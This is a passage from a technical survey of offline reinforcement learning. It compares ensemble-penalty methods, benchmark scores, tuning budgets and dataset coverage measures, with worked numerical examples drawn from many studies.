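Taking the lowest of N estimates is roughly the same as subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. By the approximation that An and colleagues use, the multiple is 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Suppose the estimates for a familiar action have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and those for an unseen action have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2:

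1. With two networks, the expected minimum is about 9.9 for the familiar action and 10.8 for the unseen one, so the policy moves towards the unseen action.
2. With ten networks, the figures are 9.7 and 8.9, and the policy stays with the familiar action.
3. If the networks had agreed on the unseen action, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its value would have stayed near 11.7 and the policy would have been free to take it.

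The small ensembles that Fujimoto and colleagues tried while developing BCQ failed to keep a policy near an expert's actions. SAC-N instead used disagreement among the networks to lower its value estimates. It sometimes needed much larger ensembles, with 200 to 500 networks for the hopping robot.

An and colleagues traced this to networks that resemble one another too closely near the data. If every network gives a recorded action a value of 10 and has a slope of 5 there, they all predict 12 at a distance of 0.4. They agree, so there is no penalty, even if the true value is 8. Their second method, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that penalises similar slopes:

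η/(N − 1) × Σ_{i≠j} ⟨∇_a Q_i(s, a), ∇_a Q_j(s, a)⟩

Each gradient has a length of 1, so the product is largest when two gradients point the same way. In the example, if half the networks slope upwards and half slope downwards, the predictions are 12 and 8, so the minimum is 8. With this term, the hopping tasks needed fewer than 50 networks.

Over 18 walking and running datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2 and SAC-N 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for SAC with the usual two networks. EDAC's policies also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL's did. EDAC's advantage was largest on random and mediocre data, where staying close to the recorded actions is least useful.

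SAC-N and EDAC both lower the estimated values of unseen actions according to how much their ensembles disagree. They fail when agreement is a poor measure of accuracy or when there are too few data to produce agreement. On a robotic-hand task with only 5,000 recorded steps, SAC-N scored 9.5 and behaviour cloning 25.8, though EDAC reached 52.1. According to Tarasov and colleagues, neither method can solve the harder mazes. The other drawback is the computation required, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the large ensemble as SAC-N's main practical problem.

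### Scores on D4RL

Most of these scores come from D4RL, the benchmark researchers usually use to compare offline methods. Its walking and running tasks come with several kinds of data. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a policy about a third as good as an expert, and "medium-expert" data from both a medium policy and an expert. "Medium-replay" data include everything an agent recorded while training to the medium level. D4RL also includes the mazes, a robotic hand with 24 joints, and a kitchen robot that must complete several jobs in sequence.

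None of the papers that introduced TD3+BC, CQL, IQL, EDAC and ReBRAC has a column for BCQ. Ghasemipour and colleagues' EMaQ study, which the section on continuous BCQ described, does report BCQ's scores on some of the same tasks:

| Method | Kitchen, complete demonstrations | Kitchen, partial demonstrations | Small maze | Medium maze | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 33.8 | 33.8 | 65.0 | 0.0 | Kumar and colleagues (CQL paper) |
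| BCQ | 26.5 | 69.3 | 25.5 | 3.5 | Ghasemipour and colleagues |
| BEAR | 0.0 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 0.0 | Kumar and colleagues (CQL paper) |
| CQL | 43.8 | 49.8 | 74.0 | 61.2 | Kumar and colleagues (CQL paper) |
| TD3+BC | – | – | 78.6 | 10.6 | Kostrikov and colleagues |
| IQL | 62.5 | 46.3 | 87.5 | 71.2 | Kostrikov and colleagues |

In the table, BCQ has the highest score on the partial kitchen demonstrations and nearly the lowest on the medium maze. The contrast is plausible because the maze requires much more stitching, but the table is a weak basis for ranking the methods. Its version of BCQ used a newer generative model than the original, and the BCQ scores come from the best setting for each task.

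Scores vary widely between papers even for behaviour cloning, which has few settings to adjust. On the complete kitchen demonstrations, it scored 27.2 in the EMaQ study, 33.8 in the CQL paper and 65.0 in the IQL paper. The 65.0 is higher than every other method's score in that column of the table.

The published results for CQL on medium-replay data from the hopping robot are just as inconsistent. The original paper reported a score of 48.6, Fujimoto and Gu got 28.6 when they reran it, An and colleagues reported 86.3, and Kostrikov and colleagues reported 95.0. Part of the spread comes from differences between versions of the dataset. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the first version generally gives lower scores than a later one, and that two papers had compared their own results on the later version with other methods' results on the first.

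### Tuning and test episodes

Every method in this section has at least one setting that controls how far the policy may depart from the data, and the best value varies between datasets. Researchers usually choose the value by testing trained policies in a simulator, which many users of offline reinforcement learning cannot do.

Tarasov and colleagues measured how much such testing is worth. They retuned TD3+BC and IQL in the same way as ReBRAC, then calculated the score to expect from the best of several policies with randomly chosen settings:

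| Tasks | Policies tried | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 1 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| Walking and running | 5 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 74.8 |
| Mazes | 1 | 6.9 | 29.8 | 67.9 |
| Mazes | 5 | 15.5 | 48.7 | 78.3 |
| Robotic hand | 1 | 23.6 | 53.1 | 44.1 |
| Robotic hand | 5 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 57.8 |

If a user can try only one policy, IQL is the best choice for two of the three groups of tasks. If the user can try five, ReBRAC is the best choice for all three. TD3+BC's score on the robotic hand nearly doubles when five policies can be tried instead of one, while IQL's hardly changes. A paper that reports only the best result after unlimited tuning doesn't show how much each algorithm depends on the number of tries.

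These figures assume that the user can measure each policy's average score exactly. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, dropped that assumption and counted individual test episodes. They also required each algorithm to have one fixed range of settings for all datasets, because many papers had chosen new settings for each task. For each algorithm and dataset, their procedure is to:

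1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the algorithm's range.
2. Pick eight of them and test one episode at a time. A standard rule decides which policy to test next, favouring those that look promising or have had few tests.
3. After each episode, record the true average score of the policy that currently looks best.
4. Repeat with other sets of eight, 500 times in all, and average the results.

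On nine datasets, no algorithm did consistently well. ReBRAC ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of test episodes, and IQL did so on four. Three methods that train a policy inside a learned simulator never beat behaviour cloning outside the walking and running tasks used to develop them. The comparison included CQL, SAC-N and EDAC but not BCQ or BEAR, so it doesn't show how BCQ would rank under equal conditions.

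More test episodes sometimes led to a worse choice, because some policies had mediocre averages but occasionally scored very high. Suppose one policy always scores 60, and an erratic one scores 90 half the time and 10 otherwise, for an average of 50. A user who runs each once and picks the higher scorer will choose the steady policy half the time. With three such erratic policies, the user will choose the steady one only an eighth of the time. Offline training tends to produce erratic policies, as Fujimoto and Gu had found, so a few trial runs are an unreliable way to pick one.

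Jackson and colleagues also used their framework to combine the two leading methods. Their TD3-AWR keeps ReBRAC's actor and critic but changes the cloning term to

(π(s) − a)² × min(A_max, exp(η(Q(s, a) − V(s))))

where A_max caps the weight and η controls how strongly it depends on the action's value. The pull towards a recorded action is now strong if the action was better than usual for that state and weak if it was worse. This relaxes the penalty where the behaviour policy made mistakes, which is where a uniform penalty does the most harm. TD3-AWR did better than ReBRAC at every number of test episodes on six of the nine datasets and worse on one. It beat IQL throughout on seven.

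### Relaxing the constraint for online training

If the agent can later act in the environment, it can test the actions it overrates, and a constraint that was necessary offline may limit its improvement. Gradually reducing the penalty is simpler than using a separate online policy, as *Value Flows* does. Tarasov and colleagues took this approach from *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) and applied it to ReBRAC. They switched off the penalty in the target and steadily lowered the actor's penalty to half its initial value, without further tuning.

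Over six mazes and four robotic-hand tasks, ReBRAC's average score rose from 55.0 to 91.1, while TD3+BC's rose from 36.7 to 45.4 and IQL's from 42.5 to 65.1. Most of ReBRAC's gain came from the robotic hand, where its average rose from 24.0 to 100.1. Cal-QL, a version of CQL designed for this purpose, finished higher in the mazes, at 97.3 compared with ReBRAC's 85.2, but its score on the robotic hand started near zero and stayed there. The IQL and Cal-QL scores come from an earlier paper that used four random seeds instead of ten.

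Online training can also undo some or all of what the agent learned offline. In one of the large mazes, TD3+BC fell from 21.5 to 0.1 and ReBRAC from 47.0 to 39.5. IQL, whose policy keeps imitating the better recorded actions as new ones are added, improved on all ten tasks, though it finished well below ReBRAC on most of them. In Kostrikov and colleagues' own tests, on an earlier version of the mazes, IQL's total score rose from 370 to 474 and CQL's from 152 to 231, but CQL dropped from 23.0 to zero in one medium maze.

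## When standard algorithms succeed without a constraint

In an appendix to the paper that introduced BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues report that DDPG learned two small tasks without BCQ's constraint, using only 5,000 steps of data per task collected by a random policy. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a pole upright, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. BCQ also learned both, with steadier value estimates on Pendulum and better returns on Reacher. Behaviour cloning would have failed because the data contain no competent behaviour to copy.

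Fujimoto and colleagues attribute DDPG's success to the small number of possible states and actions. Pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, and its action is a single torque. Spread evenly over those three dimensions, 5,000 samples would form a grid with about 17 points along each side. Hopper's state has 11 numbers and its action has three, so a million samples spread evenly over those 14 dimensions would give fewer than three points per side. A random policy also reaches few of Hopper's states, because the robot soon falls over.

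### The whole history of a DQN agent

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried much larger and more varied datasets. They recorded everything that DQN agents experienced while learning 60 Atari games, with five agents per game and 200 million frames per agent. Each action lasts four frames, so one run yields 50 million transitions. The full DQN Replay Dataset holds about 15 billion transitions. Each run begins with poor play and ends with a trained agent, so its data come from many successive policies.

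The researchers then trained several algorithms on each run's data, with no constraint or penalty to keep them near the recorded actions. They scaled the scores so that 0% is a random player and 100% the fully trained online DQN. The main results come from training with five times as many updates as the online agent had:

| Offline algorithm | Median score | Games won against online DQN | Median with the online agent's number of updates |
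|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 | 74.4% |
| DQN, Adam | 111.9% | 41 | 104.6% |
| Averaged ensemble of DQNs | 112.1% | 43 | 88.6% |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 | 115.0% |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 | 103.7% |

Unconstrained algorithms can therefore learn policies better than any in the data. But the online DQN used the original optimiser, RMSProp, while every offline algorithm that beat it on the median used Adam. Adam also improved the active agent in Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiments, so part of the gain probably comes from the optimiser. In the first row, which compares the same algorithm online and offline, the offline agent did better than the online one in only 17 of 60 games.

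The scores in the table are also the highest that each agent reached in tests run in the game at regular intervals during training, 200 in the shorter runs and 1,000 in the longer ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the offline agents began to get worse after a certain number of updates, and that a truly offline user would need another way to decide when to stop. The scores may therefore be higher than a user would get by training for a fixed time.

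### How REM combines its estimates

Random ensemble mixture, or REM, uses a network with 200 output heads. Each head gives its own value for every action, and the heads share all the layers except the last. For each batch of training data, REM draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every head and divides by the total, which gives weights α_k that add up to one. It then applies the Q-learning update to the weighted mixture, moving Σ_k α_k Q_k(s, a) towards

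y = r + γ max_{a'} Σ_k α_k Q'_k(s', a')

Suppose there are only three heads, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and two possible next actions:

| Next action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| y | 6 | 12 | 8 | 7.8 |

With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 7.8, or about 8.7. Taking each head's maximum separately would have given 10, 12 and 8, for an average target of 10.9. Mixing the heads before taking the maximum reduces the effect of an overestimate that only one head makes. When it plays, the agent uses the plain average of the heads.

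Dilution does not fully explain REM's results. The averaged ensemble in the table also averages its heads before taking the maximum, and it did no better than a single DQN with Adam. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the random weights make training more robust, much as dropout does in supervised learning. That may be right, but with 200 heads, the random mixture typically differs from the plain average by only about 4% of the heads' standard deviation. REM also needed long training to pull ahead, and it was still well behind QR-DQN after as many updates as the online agent received.

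### Smaller and poorer datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by randomly sampling whole trajectories from the datasets for five games. With 10% of the data, or 5 million transitions, REM and QR-DQN roughly matched the fully trained DQN on most of the games. With 1%, or 500,000 transitions, their performance fell drastically and the training loss diverged.

Dataset size cannot be the only factor, because the same two algorithms did poorly on 10 million transitions in the single-policy Atari benchmark. That dataset was twice as large as the 10% sample, but it came from one fixed agent, whereas a random 10% of a training history includes play from every stage. The two studies also used different training lengths and different methods of choosing which scores to report, so the comparison is only suggestive.

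Another test used only the first 20 million frames of each run (again 5 million transitions), collected while the DQN agent was still much worse than it later became. On most of the 60 games, REM and QR-DQN outperformed the best policy in that early data. An unconstrained algorithm can thus improve on mediocre play if the play is varied enough. Agarwal and colleagues attribute behaviour cloning's poor results on the full replay data to the same variety.

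### TD3 on the final buffer

Fujimoto and colleagues did not test TD3 on the final buffer, which records a noisy DDPG agent's whole training run. Agarwal and colleagues recreated that data for three robots and trained DDPG, TD3 and BCQ on it. TD3 clearly outperformed both offline DDPG and the agent that collected the data, and did about as well as BCQ.

This result undermines the broad claim that standard off-policy algorithms cannot learn from a fixed dataset. TD3 limits overestimation in ways that do not depend on which actions the dataset contains. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, on varied data, extrapolation error may cause failure only in algorithms as weak as DDPG.

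The evidence covers only the broadest of the three datasets on which DDPG had failed. The data-collecting agent was also easy to beat because its average return included early attempts and heavy noise. The tie with BCQ is more informative, but the researchers changed TD3's learning rate from its published value for that comparison and left BCQ's settings alone. Unconstrained learning does much worse on narrower data. For instance, ReBRAC did badly on D4RL once Tarasov and colleagues removed the penalty on its actor.

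### Collecting data for coverage

A DQN agent's training history is varied by accident. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, deliberately collected varied data, using a procedure they call ExORL:

1. Collect: an agent explores a simulated environment without receiving any reward for a task.
2. Relabel: the researchers choose a task and calculate the reward that each recorded transition would have earned in it.
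3. Learn: an offline algorithm trains on the relabelled data.

The experiments compared nine ways of exploring. One chose actions at random, and the other eight replaced the task's reward with an artificial one, such as a reward for reaching situations that a learned model predicts badly, for spreading out over the possible states, or for developing a set of clearly different skills. Most datasets had a million transitions. The learners were behaviour cloning, three offline algorithms (CQL, TD3+BC and CRR, which clones a filtered selection of the recorded actions) and plain TD3.

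Plain TD3 usually did best. It nearly solved standing and walking, and made some progress on running, when trained on a single set of exploratory data for a two-legged walker, relabelled for each task. Yarats and colleagues suggest that the varied data allowed more stitching and required less extreme extrapolation. TD3+BC has to stay close to the recorded actions, which is a handicap when those actions aren't useful for the new task.

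The paper's headline figure is a 106% improvement on the walker from training plain TD3 on exploratory data instead of the replay buffer of an agent that had learned to stand. The figure is averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping. The standing agent had never practised the last three, so the result mainly shows that exploratory data transfer better to new tasks. On data collected for the task being tested, TD3+BC performed best.

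Exploration did not always produce good data, and a wide variety of states is of little use if they aren't relevant to the task. For the Jaco robotic arm, the random policy produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods. Those methods drove the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. For the running cheetah, no dataset produced a policy competitive with the best possible one, probably because exploration seldom reached the speeds that earn high rewards.

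Yarats and colleagues also mixed exploratory data with data from a task-trained agent, keeping the total at a million transitions. With 25% exploratory data, plain TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as with 100%. On the original task, it needed only a fairly small share of exploratory data to match TD3+BC trained on the task data alone. Adding a modest amount of deliberately varied data to a narrow dataset might therefore be enough to make an ordinary algorithm work.

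Such data can be hard to get. A simulated walker can fall over repeatedly without harm, but a hospital cannot vary treatments at random to improve its dataset. ExORL can train without the constraint because it collects data through riskier exploration. It also requires a reward that researchers can calculate from the recorded states and actions. This is easy if the reward is walking speed but hard if it is a customer's satisfaction.

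### Why coverage can replace a constraint

When there are only a few discrete actions, broad data can include the outcomes an unconstrained learner needs to correct its value estimates. In the corridor example, one recorded move left from square 3 would have been enough. Jiang and Xie's guarantees for learning without pessimism also require the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. Data from a long training history or a random policy comes closer to this than data from a single expert.

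With continuous actions, most exact actions are missing from any dataset, and it matters whether they lie between recorded actions or beyond them. Suppose a robot joint accepts commands from −1 to 1. If all the recorded commands in some situation lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the network has to extrapolate over the other 90% of the range. If the dataset instead holds 19 commands drawn uniformly at random from the whole range, on average only 10% of the range lies beyond the highest and lowest of them. The network still has to estimate the values of unseen commands, but nearly all of these lie between recorded ones.

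Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, argue that Q-networks are fairly accurate inside the convex hull of the recorded state-action pairs and poor outside it. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the pairs. In a simple test, an agent moved along a line from −10 to 10 in steps of at most 1, and earned more reward the closer it got to the right-hand end. Q-networks trained on datasets that covered different parts of this problem generally had small errors inside the hull and just outside it, and larger errors elsewhere.

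They also proved a bound on how far a network's value for an unseen pair x can differ from its value for the nearest recorded pair x₀:

|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C (√(m d) + 2d)

Here d is the distance between x and x₀, m is the smaller of their distances from the origin, and C is a constant. With m = 1, the bound is 3C when d = 1 and 0.12C when d = 0.01. For a point inside the hull, d cannot exceed the width of the dataset, but it has no limit for points outside. The differences that Li and colleagues measured on three D4RL datasets from simulated robots followed this pattern. They tended to be smaller for points inside the hull than for most points outside it, and the largest differences grew with distance.

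The bound limits how much the network's output changes, not its error. In the earlier example of drivers who steered left (−1) or right (+1) around an obstacle, steering straight ahead (0) is halfway between the recorded actions. A network that interpolates smoothly will give it about the same value as the other two, although it leads to a crash. Interpolation is safe only if the true values also change smoothly between the recorded points.

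The proof also assumes a two-layer network of infinite width, trained in infinitely small steps. It treats the targets as nearly fixed during each round of training, so it leaves out most of the feedback that makes values diverge. Covering the range of actions is also harder in high dimensions. The range of one joint has two ends, but a 14-dimensional box has 16,384 corners, and the convex hull of the data fills the box only if the data reach every corner.

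Li and colleagues' algorithm, DOGE, still adds a constraint to TD3, but a looser one. It trains a network g(s, a) to predict the average distance from an action to the actions recorded in that state, and it keeps the policy's average distance at or below the average for the dataset. In the obstacle example, every action from −1 to +1 has an average distance of 1 from the two recorded actions, so DOGE's constraint would allow the robot to drive straight ahead.

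The looser constraint did help in a maze test. The researchers deleted the data from two small areas on the way to the goal, so that no recorded trajectory crossed them. TD3+BC, CQL and IQL all did far worse than before, while DOGE remained competitive. Apparently, its network could fill in small gaps from the surrounding data and the stricter methods could not. With the full data, DOGE's total score over six mazes was only slightly higher than IQL's (403 compared with 389).

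### Testing an unknown action during use

Like coverage, the ability to adapt may substitute for a constraint. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents that, once deployed, can try an unfamiliar action and change course if the results are poor.

An example with two slot machines and 100 rounds of play illustrates the idea. The first machine pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains only plays of that machine. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty will never play the second machine. Another agent tries the second machine for ten rounds and then settles on the better one. If the second machine pays 1 with probability 0.2, the experiment lowers the average payment from 0.5 to 0.47. If the probability is 0.8, the average rises to 0.8.

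The NEUBAY algorithm learns a set of simulators from the data, each representing one possible version of the environment. It trains a policy with memory to do well on average across all of them, without penalising unfamiliar actions. To reduce overestimation, it simulates long stretches of behaviour, often 64 to 512 steps, before using a value estimate. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the estimate's weight to 53% after 64 steps and 0.6% after 512. Versions with short simulations failed because they severely overestimated values. NEUBAY does stop a simulation when the simulators disagree too much, so it still accounts for where data are lacking.

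Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where good actions are more likely to be missing from the log. This is evidence against a general rule that offline agents must avoid unseen actions, but the approach assumes that it is possible to recover from a bad first try, which is usually true for a robot but may not be for a patient.

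### Whether more data is enough

More data usually helped in the studies above. When Yarats and colleagues increased the walker's exploratory data from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, every algorithm improved, and plain TD3 performed best at every dataset size. On the running task, though, gains were levelling off by 10 million transitions, while the policy was still short of the best possible performance.

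The benefit of broad data can also depend on having complete trajectories and an informative reward. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a conservative offline learner to schedule jobs and found that random schedules could be better training data than good ones, because they show what happens after many different choices. Each choice was penalized by the amount it delayed the finishing time of the whole schedule, so every recorded choice carried useful information. Breaking up the trajectories or using a reward less closely tied to the finishing time shrank or reversed the advantage of random data.

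In Park and colleagues' study of long robot tasks, all four standard methods failed completely on the hardest task, in which an arm has to move eight cubes into place, even with a billion transitions of data. With two cubes and data from the same kind of scripted behaviour, the methods generally improved as the data grew and could solve the task. The kind of data was therefore suitable, and the likely obstacle was the length of the task.

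The researchers also tried to remove the obstacle with networks up to 35 times as large, ten Q-networks instead of two, and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped a humanoid robot find its way through a maze, but none was enough to master all the tasks. All four methods imitated the recorded actions to some degree, so the robot experiments can't show how unconstrained algorithms would do with so much data. The evidence on an unconstrained algorithm comes from the combination lock, where ordinary DQN struggled despite uniform coverage.

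Shortening the chain of estimates between the goal and the start helped. Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, uses a model of the recorded trajectories to propose several subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. It picks the subgoal with the highest estimated value, and a cloned policy then tries to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods in the study to make real progress on all four tasks. SHARSA selects subgoals the way BCQ selects single actions, so the method that scaled best still limited its choices to ones similar to those in the data.

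Multi-step targets also shorten the chain, but *Transitive RL* (2025) found that the right number of steps varies by task. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the target follows the recorded trajectory only while the recorded action looks at least as good as the best of N actions sampled from a cloned policy, then switches to a value estimate. On the combination lock, this avoided the failures of both one-step and fixed multi-step targets.

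*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shortens the chain of estimates by repeatedly halving the route. If reaching a goal d steps away is worth γ^d, the value of a recorded route is the product of the values of its two halves. The algorithm learns the values of the shortest pieces first and then combines them in pairs, so a route of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of combining instead of a chain of about a thousand one-step estimates. Because a recorded route may not be the shortest, a separate part of the training joins pieces of different trajectories. On five of the hardest long tasks in a public benchmark, the algorithm scored 64 on average, compared with 55 for the best earlier result.

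*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) uses a learned simulator that predicts the result of several actions at once. If each prediction covers ten actions, simulating 100 steps takes only ten predictions, so errors have fewer chances to build up. The researchers report that this greatly improved simulator-based offline learning on long tasks.

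## Which properties of a dataset decide what can be learned

Plain TD3 succeeded on simulated robots when it learned from exploratory data, and DQN variants succeeded on Atari when they learned from a DQN agent's training history. Those datasets differed from narrower ones in size, quality and variety at once, so researchers need to measure these properties separately to find out which of them matters.

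### Measuring quality and coverage

Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one measure for how good the recorded behaviour is and another for how varied it is. Trajectory quality, or TQ, is

TQ(D) = (g(D) − g(D_min)) / (g(D_expert) − g(D_min))

where g is the average return of a dataset's trajectories, D_min comes from a random policy, and D_expert comes from the best policy that an online agent found. State-action coverage, or SACo, is

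SACo(D) = u(D) / u(D_ref)

where u is the number of different state-action pairs in a dataset. D_ref is a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. Schweighofer and colleagues used the complete training history of an online agent as the reference.

Take the corridor robot again, with every run starting on square 1, where a move to the left only bumps it against the wall. Three squares with two moves each make six state-action pairs. Suppose that the reference log contains all six, and that γ = 0.9. The best policy then has a return of 0.81, and a random one averages 0.43. Here are three logs of twelve moves each:

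| Log | Runs | Different pairs | SACo | Average return | TQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Four runs straight to the charger | 3 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Wandering | One run of left, right, left, right, right, right; one of left, right, right, left, right, right | 6 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Stuck | One run of twelve moves left into the wall | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | −1.1 |

For the wandering log, TQ is (0.59 − 0.43) / (0.81 − 0.43) = 0.42. A robot that cloned this log would earn about 0.62 on average, while tabular Q-learning would find the best policy, because the log contains every move. On the expert log, cloning gives the best policy, and a Q-network has to estimate the values of all three moves to the left without data.

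SACo ignores how often each pair occurs. Suppose two logs of 1,000 moves both contain all six pairs, but one divides its moves evenly and the other has 995 examples of one pair and one example of each of the rest. Their SACo is the same. Schweighofer and colleagues started from a measure that would distinguish them, the entropy of the pairs' frequencies:

H = −Σ ρ(s, a) ln ρ(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the share of the data that a pair makes up. The exponential of H acts as an effective number of pairs. It is 6 for the even log and 1.04 for the lopsided one. They preferred the simple count because it is easier to interpret, and got similar results with estimates of entropy. The distinction still matters for data like those in the tandem experiments, where an ε-greedy player tried every action but most of them very rarely.

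### 150 datasets and nine algorithms

Schweighofer and colleagues used six deterministic environments with discrete actions: two classic control tasks, two small grid worlds and two simplified Atari games. In each, they trained a DQN agent online and then built five kinds of dataset:

- random, from a policy that acts at random
- expert, from the trained agent without exploration
- mixed, with 80% random data and 20% expert data
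- noisy, from the trained agent acting at random on 20% of steps
- replay, containing everything the agent recorded while it learned

They repeated this with five random seeds, which gave 150 datasets. Each dataset held 100,000 transitions, except those for the simplified Atari games, which held 2 million. They then trained nine algorithms five times on each dataset, for a total of 6,750 runs.

| Algorithms | Datasets on which they did well |
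|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | High quality |
| DQN, QR-DQN, REM | High coverage |
| Two methods that estimate the behaviour policy's values, then act greedily | Mostly high coverage, with results that varied greatly between tasks |
| BCQ, CQL, CRR | High quality, high coverage, or moderate amounts of both |

BCQ and the other constrained methods outperformed the DQN family on average, and their advantage was largest on data with high quality and low coverage. On high-quality data, cloning performed about as well as the best offline algorithms. Replay data combined fairly high quality with fairly high coverage, which may be why most algorithms did well on it. The two methods in the third row take no maximum over unseen actions during training, yet they performed poorly on low-coverage data, as DQN did. This agrees with the tandem experiments, in which the passive agent still performed poorly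 when trained with SARSA.

Each run is scored by the best policy it produced at any point, as measured by tests in the environment, so the scores hide the late collapses that offline training is prone to. The study also shows only a correlation, because switching from expert to random data raises coverage and lowers quality at the same time.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) found the same contrast between DQN and cloning in an earlier and much smaller experiment. DQN failed on expert data from a grid world and did well on random data, while cloning did well only on the expert data. CQL had the highest returns throughout, but it needed retuning for each dataset. With a penalty weight of 0.01, it did better on the more random data and failed on the expert data, and a weight of 1 reversed this. The finding that constrained methods cope with either kind of data may therefore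 depend on someone adjusting the constraint.

### Changing coverage alone

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, separated the effect of coverage from that of the policy that collected the data. They generated datasets with an optimal policy that took random actions on a fraction ε of steps. They then added examples to a second version of each dataset so that every state-action pair appeared at least once. They trained DQN and CQL on both versions in six small environments, including pole balancing and a car on a hill.

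Without the added pairs, DQN did badly at low ε, even though the data came from an optimal or nearly optimal policy. Its returns rose as ε increased, but in some environments they fell again when the behaviour became too random. With the added pairs, DQN improved substantially in every environment. CQL already learned reliably from the narrow data, and the added pairs made no substantial difference.

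Santos and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors in the values of actions off the optimal path spread through the targets. CQL lowers the values of rare actions, so their errors spread less. The environments were almost deterministic, so one example of each state-action pair was enough to show what the action does. In a noisy environment, a single added example could mislead the learner, as the lucky outcome did in the tabular examples.

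Santos and colleagues also collected data with a wide range of other policies, including ones that preferred the worst actions. Both algorithms earned lower returns the further the data's distribution was from an optimal policy's, even when the data included every state-action pair. On the car task, DQN averaged 97% of the maximum normalised reward with data covering 68% of the pairs, compared with 94% for uniform data covering all of them.

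They built a four-state problem in which the frequencies alone decide the outcome. In state s₁, action a₁ gives a reward of 100 and nearly always ends the run, while a₂ gives −10 and leads to s₂. In s₂, a₁ gives −35 and a₂ gives 30, and both end the run. With no discounting, the agent should take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. The learner uses a linear function that forces Q(s₂, a₁) to be 1.25 times Q(s₁, a₁), although their true values are about −35 and 100, respectively. It can't fit both values, so it settles on a compromise that depends on how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset.

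Let p be the share of s₁ among the records of action a₁. Solving for the best fit gives these values:

| p | Q(s₁, a₁) | Q(s₁, a₂) | Q(s₂, a₁) | Q(s₂, a₂) | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 20 | 13.0 | 30 | s₂ only |
| 0.5 | 22.1 | 20 | 27.6 | 30 | both |
| 0.6 | 34.9 | 33.6 | 43.6 | 30 | s₁ only |
| 0.8 | 64.6 | 70.8 | 80.8 | 30 | neither |

Every dataset in the table contains all four state-action pairs, so they all have the same SACo. In the last row, bootstrapping carries the inflated value of a₁ in s₂ into the value of a₂ in s₁, and the agent chooses the wrong action in both states.

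This mechanism requires a function that cannot represent the correct values. The networks in the six larger environments could represent them, so the failures there must have another cause. Santos and colleagues suggest that values spread poorly through data that rarely follow a good path. Most uniformly drawn training samples would then come from states that a good policy never visits. Fujimoto and colleagues described this training mismatch in 2019.

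### When rewards add something to imitation

If the data come from an expert, a user could simply clone the expert's behavior. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) studied when learning from rewards does better. They concluded that in some kinds of environment, offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning even when both use expert data. They also found that a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, imperfect data can outperform a clone of an expert, especially on long tasks. In experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, offline reinforcement learning did significantly better than cloning under common conditions such as sparse rewards or noisy data.

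Data from an imperfect demonstrator could be better than data from a perfect one because it can show how to recover from mistakes. Suppose a policy cloned from a perfect expert errs on 1% of steps and can never recover, because the expert's data contain no recoveries. It would complete 37% of 100-step tasks and 2% of 400-step tasks. A second policy errs just as often, but it has learned from a clumsier demonstrator how to recover from 95% of its mistakes. It would complete 95% of the 100-step tasks and 82% of the 400-step tasks.

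A clone of the clumsy demonstrator would copy both the recoveries and the mistakes. If it erred on 20% of steps and recovered from 95% of those errors, it would fail on 1% of steps, the same rate as the cloned expert. Rewards let a learner keep the recoveries and drop the mistakes. A clone that always took the most common action could also drop mistakes that are random and rare, so rewards are most useful when mistakes are frequent or consistent.

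*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* includes an experiment with sparse rewards and noisy data. The data came from a random agent crossing a grid with lava in it, and only 3.1% of its runs earned a positive return. Cloning failed on this data, as expected. CRR, the filtered form of cloning, did better than the best recorded run, so it must have combined parts of different runs. Plain DQN also failed, although it had learned from random data in the easier grid, where the average recorded return was 0.796, compared with 0.024 in the lava grid.

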